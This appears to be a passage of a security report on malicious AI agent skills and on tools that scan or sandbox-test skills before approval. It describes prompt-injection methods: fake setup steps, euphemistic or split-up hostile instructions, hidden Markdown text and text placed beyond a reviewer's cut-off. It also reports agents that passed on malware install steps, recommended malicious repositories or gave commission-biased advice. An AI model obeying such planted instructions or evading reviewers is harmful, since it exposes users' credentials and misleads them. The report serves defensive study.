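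The library excluded certain folders from Microsoft's antivirus scans and installed a trojan called MopsStealer. The trojan created four scheduled tasks to restart itself after a reboot and could download further components, including one that stole passwords and other credentials.

The attacker got five of the fake projects onto GitHub's trending list. Together they had 2,482 stars, which users give to projects they like, but AIR thinks the attacker probably bought them. One project went from 175 stars to 567 in a week. Anyone choosing between skills by popularity would have had reason to prefer the fake.

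AIR counted 487 infected public repositories on 26 November, but most of them were not separate attacks:

| Type of repository | Number |
| - | - |
| Surviving copies of the fake skills | 413 |
| Automated copies of a fake PC version of the game GTA VI | 50 |
| Genuine repositories that the attacker altered | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop applications | 3 |
| The original fake game | 1 |

GitHub lets anyone make a linked copy, or fork, of a public repository, and forks remain when the original disappears. The attacker's account was gone by November, but the 413 forks were still online. Developers who liked the skill may have made some of them, so the number doesn't measure the attacker's effort or how many computers were infected. The forks are mainly evidence that closing an account does little to withdraw its skills, which is a problem for any registry that lists files on GitHub.

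A copy of the fake ponytail was also on skills.sh, where scanners from three security companies (Gen, Socket and Snyk) had all passed it. IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) adds that nobody had submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal. The listing was still there on 29 November, three days after AIR documented the campaign, according to Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026). Vercel had taken down the Paperclip clones within hours of a direct report, so the different response may be due to how and when AIR notified the company.

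### Skills that got past ClawHub's new checks

After the February attacks, ClawHub began screening skills with VirusTotal and a scanner called ClawScan. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for malicious skills that remained available between February and May and found five. After Unit 42 reported them, ClawHub deleted the skills and banned the accounts.

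Two of the skills posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and used the same fake setup step as ClawHavoc, with a new server and a different Mac stealer. ClawHub's audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. A third skill came from the original wave. Its author had made a text file so large that some scanners would skip it. The security company JFrog had exposed this skill in March, but it could still be downloaded in mid-May. ClawHub could have fixed both problems with little effort by holding back any file too large to scan and acting on published reports.

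The other two skills made money without installing malware. One, money-radar, gave financial advice. It told the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server before answering any question, and to always recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list without updating the skill. Comparison websites also make money from commissions, so a version that disclosed them might have been legitimate, but users would normally expect an agent's advice to be independent.

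The last skill, letssendit, had agents pay cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet. Once enough agents had joined, he could buy a new token at the lowest price before distributing any to the agents. He could then sell his share when outside buyers mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 calls this a novel pump-and-dump scheme but does not report how much anyone lost.

### How far the attacks relied on the agent

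ClawHavoc would largely still work if no agent were involved and a person read the skill's text, for example in an ordinary software manual. The setup sections that Koi reproduces contain instructions for the reader to open a website, download a file or paste a command. Antiy describes the method as deceiving the user without having OpenClaw do the downloading.

Trend Micro describes agents as trusted intermediaries that present a fake requirement to users, who then type in their own passwords. Unit 42 describes setup instructions that the agent itself was meant to carry out. These accounts are compatible, since an agent with a terminal can run a command that another agent would pass on to its user.

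The choice of model could affect whether such an attack succeeds. VPN Central's *Malicious OpenClaw Skills Deploy Atomic macOS Stealer Through Fake Driver Prompts*, a brief account of the same type of attack, reports that GPT-4o asked users to install the fake program, while Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the attack and refused. The account does not give the number of trials, so it is weak evidence about either model.

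A sandbox around the agent would stop a malicious command that the agent runs, but not one that a user pastes into their own terminal.

The Paperclip clones depended more on the agent, which had to open the setup guide and carry out a step in it for the attack in the skill documents to succeed. But the attacker had also already put malicious code into the server software, and on 30 July he added a script that ran when someone installed the copied program. The PyPI packages didn't need an agent to follow instructions either. He apparently treated instructions to agents as one more way to start the same ordinary credential stealer.

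Of these attacks, TrojanPony relied least on the agent. An agent might run the installation command or call the infected tool, but the malware started as part of the skill's normal operation, so the agent did not have to follow a hostile instruction in the text. Training the model to resist prompt injection would therefore have helped little. Scanning executable files and isolating the whole installation would have been more relevant defences.

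Only money-radar and letssendit relied almost entirely on the agent following their instructions. They also did things a user might not notice or might even have agreed to, such as recommending a product or joining a token launch. Such skills could be especially hard to vet because the reviewer has to judge both whether a business is honest and whether a program is safe.

| | ClawHavoc | Paperclip clones | TrojanPony |
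| - | - | - | - |
| Main disguise | New skills for popular tasks | Honest copies, altered later | Working copies of popular skills |
| What started the malware | A fake setup step, usually carried out by the user | The agent following a setup guide, or installing or using the copied software | Installing or using the skill |
| Role of the agent's obedience | Often small | Large for the skill documents | Small |
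| Time available | A few days for most skills | About three weeks after the change | About four months for some copies |

Agents also influence whether people find malicious software. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) describes FakeGit, a campaign uncovered by the security company Island. The campaign involved about 7,600 repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. When Island asked Claude Code for a free skill for writing cinematic prompts, Claude Code found a genuine repository and a malicious one. In one run, it recommended the genuine repository but also passed on the malicious one's installation steps, including advice to click past a Windows warning. In other runs, it inspected the malicious repository and refused to recommend it.

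When Island asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free Walmart MCP server, both recommended a malicious repository as their top choice. The agents did not need to install anything themselves, because a user who trusted the recommendation could do so. More than 600 listings for FakeGit repositories also appeared on public AI registries, including LobeHub. Some of these registries reproduced the malicious download link on their own pages.

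### Which attacks come to light

Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Koi announced a skill scanner in the same post as ClawHavoc, Antiy recommends its own products, and Unit 42 recommends those of its parent company, Palo Alto Networks. This does not make the findings false. Several companies examined ClawHavoc independently, and Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) traced another lookalike skill to the same server Koi had identified. But a company gains more from publishing a large or unusual attack than an ordinary one. Koi and Unit 42 are also less separate than they appear, since Palo Alto Networks lists Koi's software among its own products.

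Published reports cover only attacks that investigators could detect. The ClawHavoc skills shared a template and a few servers, so anyone who recognised one could find hundreds more. Zenity discovered the Paperclip clones because the malicious program ran during its tests. A single skill written to attack one company, and to act only on that company's computers, would probably not appear in any of these reports. Registries therefore have to be able to stop the methods used in the known cases, but they cannot infer from those cases which methods attackers use most.

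Investigators can more easily show what malware searches for than what it has stolen. Zenity's list of 127 locations shows where the program searched, and the descriptions of Atomic Stealer come largely from analysis of its code. None of the three campaigns has a published total of infected computers or stolen money. The letssendit scheme might be easier to measure because it used Solana, a network that keeps a public record of payments.

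In TrojanPony, the attacker used a stolen GitHub access token belonging to a developer known as Akagi201 to add malicious files to the 20 genuine repositories in AIR's count. It is unclear whether the attacker obtained the token through a fake skill or in some other way.

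## Tests of scanners that read a skill before approval

A scanner reads a skill's files and returns a verdict without running the skill. Scanners from three security companies passed the fake copy of ponytail, and ClawHub's own audit passed a skill that led users to malware that steals data from Macs. Researchers have tested the main scanners on skills known to be malicious or harmless, so there is reasonable evidence of what each type detects and how often it raises a false alarm.

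### Rules, language models and malware databases

Rule-based scanners search for patterns that their developers specified in advance, such as a command that downloads and runs a program, a script that reads a password file, or a phrase telling a model to ignore its instructions. Rules are fast and give the same result every time. In *SkillSieve*, Hou and Yang (2026) used about 60 text rules and simple code analysis to check 49,592 ClawHub skills in 31 minutes on a $440 computer. But rules miss attacks that their developers did not foresee, and they cannot determine whether a skill has a good reason to open a password file.

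A language-model reviewer reads the skill's text, often with the findings of a rule-based scanner, and judges whether the skill's behaviour fits its stated purpose. It can recognise a harmful instruction even when no rule matches the wording. However, its verdicts depend on the model, and the skill's author can attempt prompt injection by addressing the reviewer in the text.

Malware databases such as Google's VirusTotal check files with many antivirus engines. They are good at recognising malware that someone has already analysed, but they usually find no match for a new text file that contains a harmful instruction. VirusTotal's Code Insight feature also uses a Gemini model to read files, so the three types overlap in practice.

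ClawHub scans skills in three ways. Saha and colleagues give the most detailed account of the process, as of May 2026, though ClawHub may have changed it since. A rule-based scanner first checks the skill's folder. ClawScan, a language-model reviewer, then reads SKILL.md and other text files, along with the first scanner's findings. It considers the skill's purpose, the scope of its instructions, how the skill installs software, whether it asks for more credentials than it needs, and whether it seeks lasting or elevated access. VirusTotal scans the packaged folder.

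Each stage can return clean, suspicious or malicious, and the worst of the three verdicts becomes the final one. Only a malicious verdict blocks a skill. A suspicious skill stays available with a warning.

A scanner that takes the worst verdict from its stages catches an attack if any one stage detects it, but false alarms also accumulate. If three independent stages each wrongly flagged 5% of harmless skills, together they would flag 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%.

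### Ninety-four hostile sentences

Saha and colleagues built a copy of this process on their own computers so they could test it without uploading anything harmful. They took the 100 ClawHub skills from their search experiment and kept the 47 that were in English and passed all three stages. They used GPT-5 to write two malicious instructions for each skill and checked them by hand. Each instruction was a single plain sentence related to the skill's purpose. One of these instructions told the agent to treat emails from a particular sender as commands.

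The scanners flagged all 94 altered skills but classified only 68.2% as malicious. The rest would have stayed on ClawHub with a warning.

The researchers then changed how the harm appeared in SKILL.md, in four different ways:

| Version of the skill | Judged malicious | Still available |
| - | - | - |
| Plain hostile sentence | 68.2% | 31.8% |
| With text meant to sway the reviewer | 63.5% | 36.5% |
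| Harm in euphemistic wording | 26.1% | 73.9% |
| Harm spread over a checklist | 33.7% | 66.3% |
| Harm beyond the text the reviewer receives | 0% | 100% |

None of these percentages except the 0% and 100% in the last row corresponds to a whole number out of 94, so a few variants were probably missing from most of the tests. The differences are large enough that this hardly matters.

Trying to persuade the reviewer to approve a skill achieved little, but euphemistic wording worked much better. It replaces hostile terms with the language of routine office automation, so a reviewer that reacts to tone or vocabulary finds little to flag. A better reviewer would first list what each step does, including which data it takes and where it sends them, and then check whether the task requires it. Such a list would show that a step copies a traveller's passport to an unknown address, whatever the skill's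 author called it.

The checklist versions split the harm into several small conditions for finishing the task. Each condition could look like good practice on its own, so a reviewer has to judge them together. The scanners often rated these skills suspicious, and rated only 23.9% of them clean. A registry that also held back suspicious skills would have stopped about three quarters of them.

The last failure occurred because the process gave the reviewer only the beginning of a long SKILL.md to save on model use. An agent reads the whole file. The cut-off was well below the maximum length that the format recommends, so even an ordinary skill could exceed it. When the hostile sentence came after the cut-off, the scanners judged 87.1% of the skills clean and blocked none. The registry can fix this by reviewing long files in overlapping pieces.

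Reading the whole file would not help with the euphemisms or checklists, since the reviewer had already received both and misjudged them. A registry that fixes the cut-off should therefore expect its results to match those for whatever wording the attacker uses.

Saha and colleagues checked their copy of ClawHub's process against its published verdicts, but the copy may still differ from the real process. They also did not test whether agents obey the reworded instructions. Some rewordings might make an instruction too vague to follow, although agents in Skill-Inject often carried out harmful steps that sounded like company procedure.

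#### Whether to block suspicious skills

Blocking every skill labelled suspicious would have stopped all 94 plain hostile sentences, but it would also have removed much of the registry. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, report that ClawHub's scanners labelled 46.8% of its skills suspicious in early 2026, compared with 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Many GitHub projects appear in more than one of these catalogues, so part of the difference must come from the scanners rather than the skills.

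A registry could instead hold suspicious new releases until a person has reviewed them. Guo and colleagues cite a figure of more than 500 submissions a day on major platforms. If scanners flagged 46.8% of those, reviewers would have to read about 230 skills a day, which is a lot for a free service. Fewer false alarms would make a stricter policy more practical, so the false-alarm rate affects security as well as convenience for honest authors.

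### Comparing scanners on the same skills

Developers usually test a scanner on their own choice of samples, which makes published accuracy figures hard to compare. Guo and colleagues ran 12 scanner configurations on MalSkillBench, their collection of 3,944 malicious skills, and on 4,000 harmless ones. Their software generated 3,214 of the malicious skills, 703 came from real attacks on ClawHub, and 27 from the test files of existing scanners. The harmless skills were the most downloaded on ClawHub. These are six of the results:

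| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
| - | - | - | - |
| Sentry Skill Scanner | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

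The trade-off between detection and false alarms is clearest in Cisco's scanner, which the researchers tested with and without a language model. Adding the model raised the detection rate from 35.6% to 92.7%, but the scanner also flagged almost four times as many harmless skills.

The models were worst at detecting skills that manipulate the agent's answers, for example by adding biased or false content. AI-Infra-Guard detected 35.8% of these and Cisco's scanner 32.1%. The money-radar skill on ClawHub manipulated answers in much the same way, by steering users towards products that earned its publisher a commission. Legitimate skills also include instructions on how to answer, so the reviewer has to decide whose interest the instruction serves.

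VirusTotal detected 87.9% of the 703 real attacks, compared with 21.6% of attacks overall. Two accounts had published 81% of these skills, and most used a fake prerequisite to deliver malware. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials in other ways. The 87.9% rate is accurate for past attacks, but a registry could not expect the same rate once attackers changed their method.

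VirusTotal's near-perfect record on harmless skills may also overstate its accuracy. Those skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal, so it had little opportunity to raise a false alarm. A few of them may be malicious skills that ClawHub missed, in which case some of the other scanners' alarms were correct.

Guo and colleagues tested 11 tools made for other purposes. GuardDog, a scanner for software packages, detected 15.4% of the malicious skills. Attention Tracker, a detector for prompt injection, flagged every skill, harmless or not, presumably because skills consist largely of instructions to a model. Pairing a package scanner with a prompt-injection detector could raise detection to 100%, but the pairs that detected nearly all malicious skills also flagged most of the harmless ones.

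### Following data through text and code

Newer detectors try to reconstruct what a skill would do before judging it. MalSkills, which Wang and colleagues built, does this in three stages. It first collects sensitive operations, such as reading a file, running a command or contacting a server. It uses 2,665 rules to find them in code and configuration files, and a language model to find those that the prose only implies. It then works out what each operation acts on and links the operations into a graph. In the troubleshooting skill that stole cloud keys, the graph connects the key file to the diagnostic bundle and the bundle to the upload. Finally, MalSkills uses fixed patterns and a language model to judge the connected sequence.

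On 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, MalSkills detected 92 of the malicious ones and raised five false alarms. Researchers often summarise such results as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged skills that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

MalSkills scored 93%, compared with 88% for Cisco's scanner. The false alarms came mainly from skills with installation steps, scheduled tasks or web scraping. Most of the malicious skills that were missed sent users to outside downloads or relied on persuasion, with no obvious sensitive operation.

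Wang and colleagues also tested MalSkills with one component switched off at a time. Without the language model that searches for operations, it still caught 91 of the 100 malicious skills. Without the model that makes the final judgement, it raised 49 false alarms instead of five. On these samples, rules found nearly all the evidence, and the judging model mainly served to clear harmless skills. The malicious samples came from reported ClawHub attacks, which mostly contained recognisable commands, so the result is weak evidence of how well MalSkills would detect attacks written purely in prose.

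MalSkills did much worse in a later retest. Zhao and colleagues ran it with five language models on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, and its F1 score averaged 74.2%. It still detected 93.7% of the malicious skills, but it flagged about 60% of the harmless ones, up from 5% in the original test. The retest used different models and different samples, and either could explain the worse result. In the original paper, the F1 score varied between 76% and 93% depending on the model.

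Zhao and colleagues compared it with their own detector, SCS, which gives the language model a smaller role. In SCS the model translates each instruction in SKILL.md into simple statements of the form

*v* = *f*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ)

where *f* is one of a limited set of operations, such as reading a file or sending data, the *a* terms are its inputs, and *v* is the result. A sentence about formatting produces no statement. A sentence that tells the agent to read a key and upload it produces two, and the second takes the first one's result as its input. SCS then joins these statements to the skill's code in a single graph. It labels each piece of data by where it came from, how sensitive it is and what it can be used to do, and carries the labels along the graph. Fixed rules decide whether the outcome is dangerous, for example when a secret reaches an outside address.

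The translation was fully correct for 92.5% to 94.5% of 400 instructions, depending on the model. SCS detected 95.2% of the malicious skills on average, with an F1 score of 86.9%, but it also flagged about 24% of the harmless ones. Tracing the data therefore does not remove the need to judge whether the user would want it sent.

AI-Infra-Guard came second with an average of 82.9%, but nearly all of the difference is due to its poor results with one model, GPT-OSS-120B. With the other four models, AI-Infra-Guard and SCS both average about 87%, but SCS depends less on the choice of model and uses about a quarter as many tokens.

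The researchers also ran SCS on 66,157 ClawHub skills. It flagged 2,473, and after test runs and manual review they confirmed 627 as malicious. Only 23 of these were still in ClawHub's public records on 15 July 2026, 19 labelled malicious and four suspicious. Two publishers, one of them the ClawHavoc account hightower6eu, had made 88% of the 627. Removing their skills accounts for most of the drop, so the drop is limited evidence of how well ClawHub's scanners work.

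### Weighing evidence against the stated purpose

Sending every skill to a large commercial model costs money and may expose private code. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a detector, SkillLite, built around a small version of Google's Gemma 4 that can run on a local machine. Small models tend to miss harmful details scattered across a large folder, so SkillLite has ordinary programs gather the evidence first. The model reads SKILL.md separately and lists the abilities that the skill's purpose would require. It then receives the evidence, with the surrounding text or code, and judges whether the purpose justifies it.

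On MalSkillBench, SkillLite flagged 86.9% of the malicious skills and 5.1% of the harmless ones, taking about 27 seconds per skill. AI-Infra-Guard, using the same small model, flagged 91.1% of the malicious skills and 23.0% of the harmless ones.

The results on real attacks are more mixed. Ou and colleagues tested scanners on the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed, along with 299 harmless ones. SkillLite had a slightly higher F1 score than AI-Infra-Guard (80.7% against 79.7%) and raised about 36 fewer false alarms, but it detected 116 of the attacks while AI-Infra-Guard detected 137. A registry with people to check alerts might reasonably prefer AI-Infra-Guard. Two of SkillLite's authors also worked on these two benchmarks, so a retest by another group would be useful.

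In a separate test, SkillLite's detection rate fell from 96.1% to 29.2% when the researchers removed the step that works out the skill's purpose. That step relies on text the attacker writes, so an attacker who wants to steal files by uploading them can describe the skill as a backup service. Most of the real attacks that SkillLite missed were skills whose behaviour seemed to fit their description.

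SkillSieve saves money by applying expensive checks only to skills that look suspicious. Its rules let about 86% of ClawHub's skills through without consulting a model. For the rest, a language model gives separate scores between 0 and 1 for a mismatch between the stated purpose and the instructions (*A*), unjustified permissions (*B*), concealment (*C*), and conflicts between files (*D*). SkillSieve combines them as

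risk = 0.35*A* + 0.25*B* + 0.25*C* + 0.15*D*

and passes skills with a risk of at least 0.4 to three other models. If the three disagree, they see each other's evidence and vote again. When two of them still consider the skill safe and one does not, SkillSieve holds the skill for a person to review.

Hou and Yang tested a three-stage scanner on 55 malicious and 335 harmless skills. The first stage, a set of rules, flagged all 55 malicious skills and 106 harmless ones. The second stage cut the false alarms to 28 and the third cut them to five, but the full scanner missed three malicious skills. Its F1 score was 92.9%, and it cost an average of $0.006 per skill.

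These percentages are imprecise because the test included only 55 malicious skills. The researchers also set the first stage's threshold just low enough to catch every malicious skill in the same test, so that stage's perfect detection rate would probably not hold for new attacks. No weight in the formula reaches 0.4, so even the highest possible score on one check cannot send a skill to the final stage. A skill whose only fault is a script that contradicts its description would therefore pass.

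ClawHub flags a skill if any stage raises an alarm, whereas SkillSieve flags it only if it fails each stage in turn. SkillSieve's approach keeps false alarms low, but a malicious skill that an early stage wrongly clears gets no further checks. In a further test, SkillSieve detected all 100 disguised skills, but each contained credential theft that its first stage could recognise. A euphemistic instruction like those in the ClawHub experiment might score too low to be sent to any model.

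### Why harmless skills look malicious

Scanners usually examine a skill folder on its own, although many skills are part of a larger software project. A skill that reads cloud keys and connects to a server looks alarming in isolation, but ordinary in the repository of a deployment tool whose documentation and code describe the same steps.

Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 distinct skills and tested how much considering a skill's repository changes a scanner's verdict. They took high-risk alerts for skills with an available GitHub repository and scored each repository on whether the skill's function matched the project's documentation and code, and on how established the project was, judging by its age, size, activity and popularity. Of 2,887 flagged skill-repository pairs, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

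This suggests that most of the alerts were false. However, the 0.52% covers only flagged skills with a repository, so it is not the share of malicious skills on the registries. The score also measures whether a skill fits its project, and a malicious skill may fit. For instance, the Paperclip attacker's setup guide was in a full copy of the real project, and the TrojanPony attacker had probably bought his projects' popularity.

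An attacker can also acquire a real project's history by taking over its abandoned repository. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven repositories open to this kind of takeover, affecting 121 listed skills, one of which had more than 1,000 installations. They describe their score as a way to sort alerts, not as a final judgment. A registry could use it to decide which flagged skills people should review first, but should not clear a skill because its repository looks respectable.

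Security tools are particularly hard for scanners to classify because they often do the same things as an attacker. A skill that checks other skills for prompt injection may contain a list of hostile phrases, and each phrase can trigger a rule. Often the only difference from an attack is that the system's owner has agreed to the test, and the skill's files don't record that agreement.

Even people find such cases difficult. Reviewers checked the labels of Hou and Yang's 390 skills in several rounds in April 2026, but a final audit in July changed one developer tool's label from malicious to harmless. A registry could give security tools their own category with a clear warning. It should still scan them, because attackers would otherwise put their skills in that category.

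SkillSieve's rules flagged 14 of 52 packages for the workplace platform Feishu, but the language model then dismissed 13 of them as normal for that platform. Rules written for one kind of software evidently need adjusting before a registry applies them to another.

### Text that human reviewers do not see

Human reviewers can miss instructions that a scanner could catch. In October 2026, VirusTotal reported that the page a person sees can differ from the text the agent reads. SKILL.md is written in Markdown, a plain-text format in which symbols mark headings, lists and links. A website normally shows the formatted page, which leaves out comments in the source, and some characters are invisible. The agent receives the raw file, so a reviewer could read every word on a skill's page and still approve an instruction that the page didn't show.

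Attacks are less likely to work when the instruction is hidden. When Guo and colleagues generated skills with hidden instructions, 62.5% passed their check for working attacks, compared with 89.7% when the whole skill served as a cover story for the instruction. An agent apparently follows an instruction more readily when the surrounding text supports it.

Hidden text is among the easiest weaknesses in this area to fix. A program can compare the displayed page with the raw file and mark every difference without judging what the text means. Registries could also remove invisible characters that serve no purpose in the language the skill is written in. Users who follow Anthropic's advice to audit a skill should open its files in an editor that shows the raw text.

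### What a "pass" label can claim

A pass means that a particular scanner found nothing it was designed to flag in the files it read on a certain date. How reassuring this is depends on the scanner, which a simple green tick would not identify. In MalSkillBench, VirusTotal would have passed 78.4% of the malicious skills, and Sentry's scanner 1.6%.

Scanners also differ in which files they cover. *SkillScreen* (2026), for example, scores only a skill's Markdown text and sends high-scoring skills to a person. It does not cover harm that exists only in the bundled code, so a pass does not mean that anyone has checked the scripts.

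An accurate label on a scanned skill would give the date of the scan and name the scanner, its version and any language model it used. It would also identify the exact files by a hash, because an author can change a skill after review, and state whether the scanner read them in full. If a file was too long or a scan failed, the label should say "not reviewed", since users may assume that a skill without a verdict is safe.

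Passes from several scanners deserve less confidence than the same number of independent checks, because tools that rely on similar evidence tend to miss the same attacks. The three scanners that cleared the fake ponytail all examined the same listing. Passes also do not cover what a skill downloads later or how a particular agent will act on its instructions. A registry can therefore defend the claim "no known problems found in these files", but not the claim that a skill is safe.

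## Tests that run a skill before approval

An attacker can reword a malicious instruction, but stealing a password still requires reading it and sending it somewhere. Both steps need system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. An execution test runs the skill in isolation and records these calls, however innocent the text looks. Installing malware and deleting files leave similar records because both change the disk.

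*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents the most thorough execution test so far. The researchers first disguised known malicious skills without changing their behaviour, and most of the disguised skills passed the scanners. They then built SkillDetonate, which assesses a skill only by what happens when an agent uses it.

### Following a secret through a test run

SkillDetonate has an ordinary agent use the skill inside a container. The experiments used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with a DeepSeek model. A layer between the agent and the disk answers every request to open a file. It returns the skill's own files unchanged. If the agent or a script requests a file on a list of sensitive files, such as one containing cloud keys, the layer returns a numbered marker instead of the contents. For any other file, it reports that the file does not exist.

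The model receives markers instead of the real keys, so no real secret is at risk. If the model later writes a command or web request that contains a marker, the data must have come from the key file. This lets SkillDetonate follow data through the model's context, which ordinary monitoring software cannot do.

Scripts can also copy, compress or encrypt data before sending it. SkillDetonate therefore uses a monitoring facility in the Linux kernel to record which process reads and writes which file. When a process reads labelled data, every file it writes afterwards gets the same label, so encrypting the data does not remove the label. This also labels some unrelated files, such as a log that a program writes after reading a key.

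The verdict comes from checking these records against two rules, without considering the agent's own opinion of the skill. First, labelled data must not reach an outside address that isn't on an approved list. Second, after reading the skill, the agent may write only to approved folders and may not install or run programs from untrusted sources.

Some skills create new instructions while they run, for example by unpacking an archive. A test limited to the original files would not carry them out. When a run writes a new instruction file into the skill's folder, SkillDetonate gives its text to the agent in the same session and continues recording.

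### Detection on synthetic and real attacks

Ji and colleagues first tested SkillDetonate on 150 synthetic malicious skills from a benchmark called SkillJect, each in its original form and two disguised ones. SkillDetonate detected 97% of these 450 cases and flagged 2% of the harmless cases (3 of 150). Cisco's scanner detected only 64% of the undisguised malicious skills.

Switching off the labels hardly changed detection but raised false alarms from 2% to 16%, because a harmless skill that uses the network then looks much like one that steals data. Without the step that feeds new instructions back to the agent, detection of skills that unpack themselves fell from 95% to 30%.

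Ji and colleagues took their real attacks from the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues had collected, keeping the 622 whose harm they could reproduce on a single Linux machine. SkillDetonate detected 87% of them, averaged over the original and disguised forms. Ji and colleagues treat this as a minimum, but a registry with the same sandbox would also receive skills like the 81 they left out. A Linux sandbox could not have run TrojanPony's Windows program, for instance. If the registry missed all 81, its detection rate across the 703 would be about 77%. Two accounts published most of the 703 skills, so the result depends heavily on a few templates.

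In most of the misses, the agent read the malicious instruction but did not carry it out. Others needed a working server, key or account that the sandbox lacked, and a few ran past the 15-minute limit.

### What running adds to reading

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, compared the two kinds of evidence directly. They gave the same system of language models different information about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills:

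| Evidence | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
| - | - | - |
| The skill's files | 54 of 80 | 21 of 60 |
| Files and a rule-based scan | 28 of 80 | 3 of 60 |
| Files and a test run | 63 of 80 | 5 of 60 |
| All three | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 |

The test run helped most, but part of the gain may have come from having a better model read each skill. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the tests and was told to skip anything harmful and note what it had skipped. The judging system, built on smaller Qwen models, therefore received Opus's reading of each skill along with the system records. A clearly dangerous instruction that Opus had skipped could count almost as heavily as observed harm. Giving the judging system Opus's written assessment without running the skill would show how much of the gain came from Opus's reading.

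Most studies run only skills that a scanner has already flagged. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, ran all but three of 6,309 skills from SkillsMP and ClawHub. Three of the five authors work for Metano Labs, which makes the scanner they used. Reading the skills flagged 303 as threats and running them flagged 44, with only 11 flagged by both. The 33 flagged only by running may not all be attacks, because the runs flagged just three types of threat, two of which the researchers already knew to produce false alarms, and human review of the flagged skills was unfinished.

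In the study, half the skills appeared able to run shell commands, but only about one in twelve was recorded doing so, because a single session uses few of a skill's functions. A clean run is therefore weak evidence of safety. When Zhao and colleagues check their detector's findings, they allow for this by not counting a refusal, an unmet condition or an incomplete run as a sign that a skill is harmless. A registry could likewise label a skill "test incomplete" after such a result instead of passing it.

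An alarm can also be caused by something the agent does even without the skill. For a smaller group of skills, Pandey and colleagues also ran the agent without the skill, and it used the shell and read environment variables every time. Testers therefore need a comparison run to know what the skill changed. *SkillSentry* (2026) bases its verdict on whether the skill caused an effect and whether that effect goes beyond what the skill advertises.

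### How many alarms are correct

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Let *p* be the malicious share of skills, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is then

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table applies SkillDetonate's 97% and 2% to a registry of 100,000 skills. The first column uses the 0.16% malicious share that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, and the second uses an assumed share of 5%.

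| | 0.16% malicious | 5% malicious |
| - | - | - |
| Malicious skills | 160 | 5,000 |
| Malicious skills detected | 155 | 4,850 |
| Malicious skills missed | 5 | 150 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 1,997 | 1,900 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 7% | 72% |

At 0.16%, reviewers would check about 14 alarms for each malicious skill they found. If each check took half an hour, the whole registry would need about 1,080 hours, or 27 working weeks for one person, which is manageable once. A registry that banned authors automatically would punish about 13 honest authors for every attacker. It would do better to hold the skill, show the author what the test recorded and let a person decide. Most appeals would deserve to succeed, but reviewers who clear nearly every skill may stop looking closely.

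At 5%, holding flagged skills automatically is easier to justify because most of them are malicious. But the number of honest authors affected barely changes, so the registry needs almost as much capacity for appeals. Honest authors would probably file more than their share of appeals, since a mass uploader can open another account, so reviewers should not assume that 72% of the people who appeal are attackers. The 150 missed skills also become a serious problem, especially if some of them are popular.

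Pandey and colleagues' scanner flagged 5.4% of skills as malicious or suspicious, but these verdicts are unconfirmed, and the most common threat type was openly published hacking tools. A 5% share of malicious skills is more plausible during a mass upload such as ClawHavoc, or among skills that a scanner has already selected. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that 3.7% of their preselected candidates proved malicious.

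The 2% false-positive rate is the least certain number in the calculation. It comes from three false alarms in 150 cases, which is consistent with a true rate between about 0.4% and 6%, or roughly 400 to 6,000 false alarms in the first column. The real uncertainty is greater because the 150 cases were three versions of the same 50 skills. Real registries may also contain more difficult cases. In Chen and colleagues' study of leaked credentials, 907 harmless skills, over 5% of the sample, set off the tests. SkillDetonate could flag many such skills unless someone had approved each destination in advance.

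Preselecting suspicious skills raises the malicious share of those tested, but it probably raises the false-positive rate too, because the harmless skills that remain are the ones that look suspicious. Test runs by Liu, Chen and colleagues flagged about 15% of the candidates that the researchers did not later confirm as malicious. Their runtime checks were cruder than SkillDetonate's, so a better test might produce fewer false positives in this group, but a rate as low as 2% is unlikely.

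Execution tests still compare well with scanners. Sentry's scanner has a false-positive rate of 23.4%, so it would flag more than 23,000 harmless skills in the first column, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

### Skills that stay harmless during the test

Running a skill for longer than the 60 seconds in Liu, Chen and colleagues' study can catch hidden behavior that starts after a short delay, but not behavior that waits for a date, a phrase or a particular company's computer. A tester can change the clock and vary the requests, but cannot try every condition. Reading the skill's files sometimes works better. Pandey and colleagues found a group of skills with a setup script that made lasting changes to the agent's configuration. The agent never ran the script in the test because no other file mentioned it.

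Other skills need a particular account. An accounting skill may do nothing until it logs in to the user's accounting service, and SkillDetonate's markers cannot serve as working passwords. Registries could create test accounts for the most popular services and simulate some of the others. Detecting attacks that store something in one session and use it in the next requires at least two runs in a sandbox that keeps its files between them.

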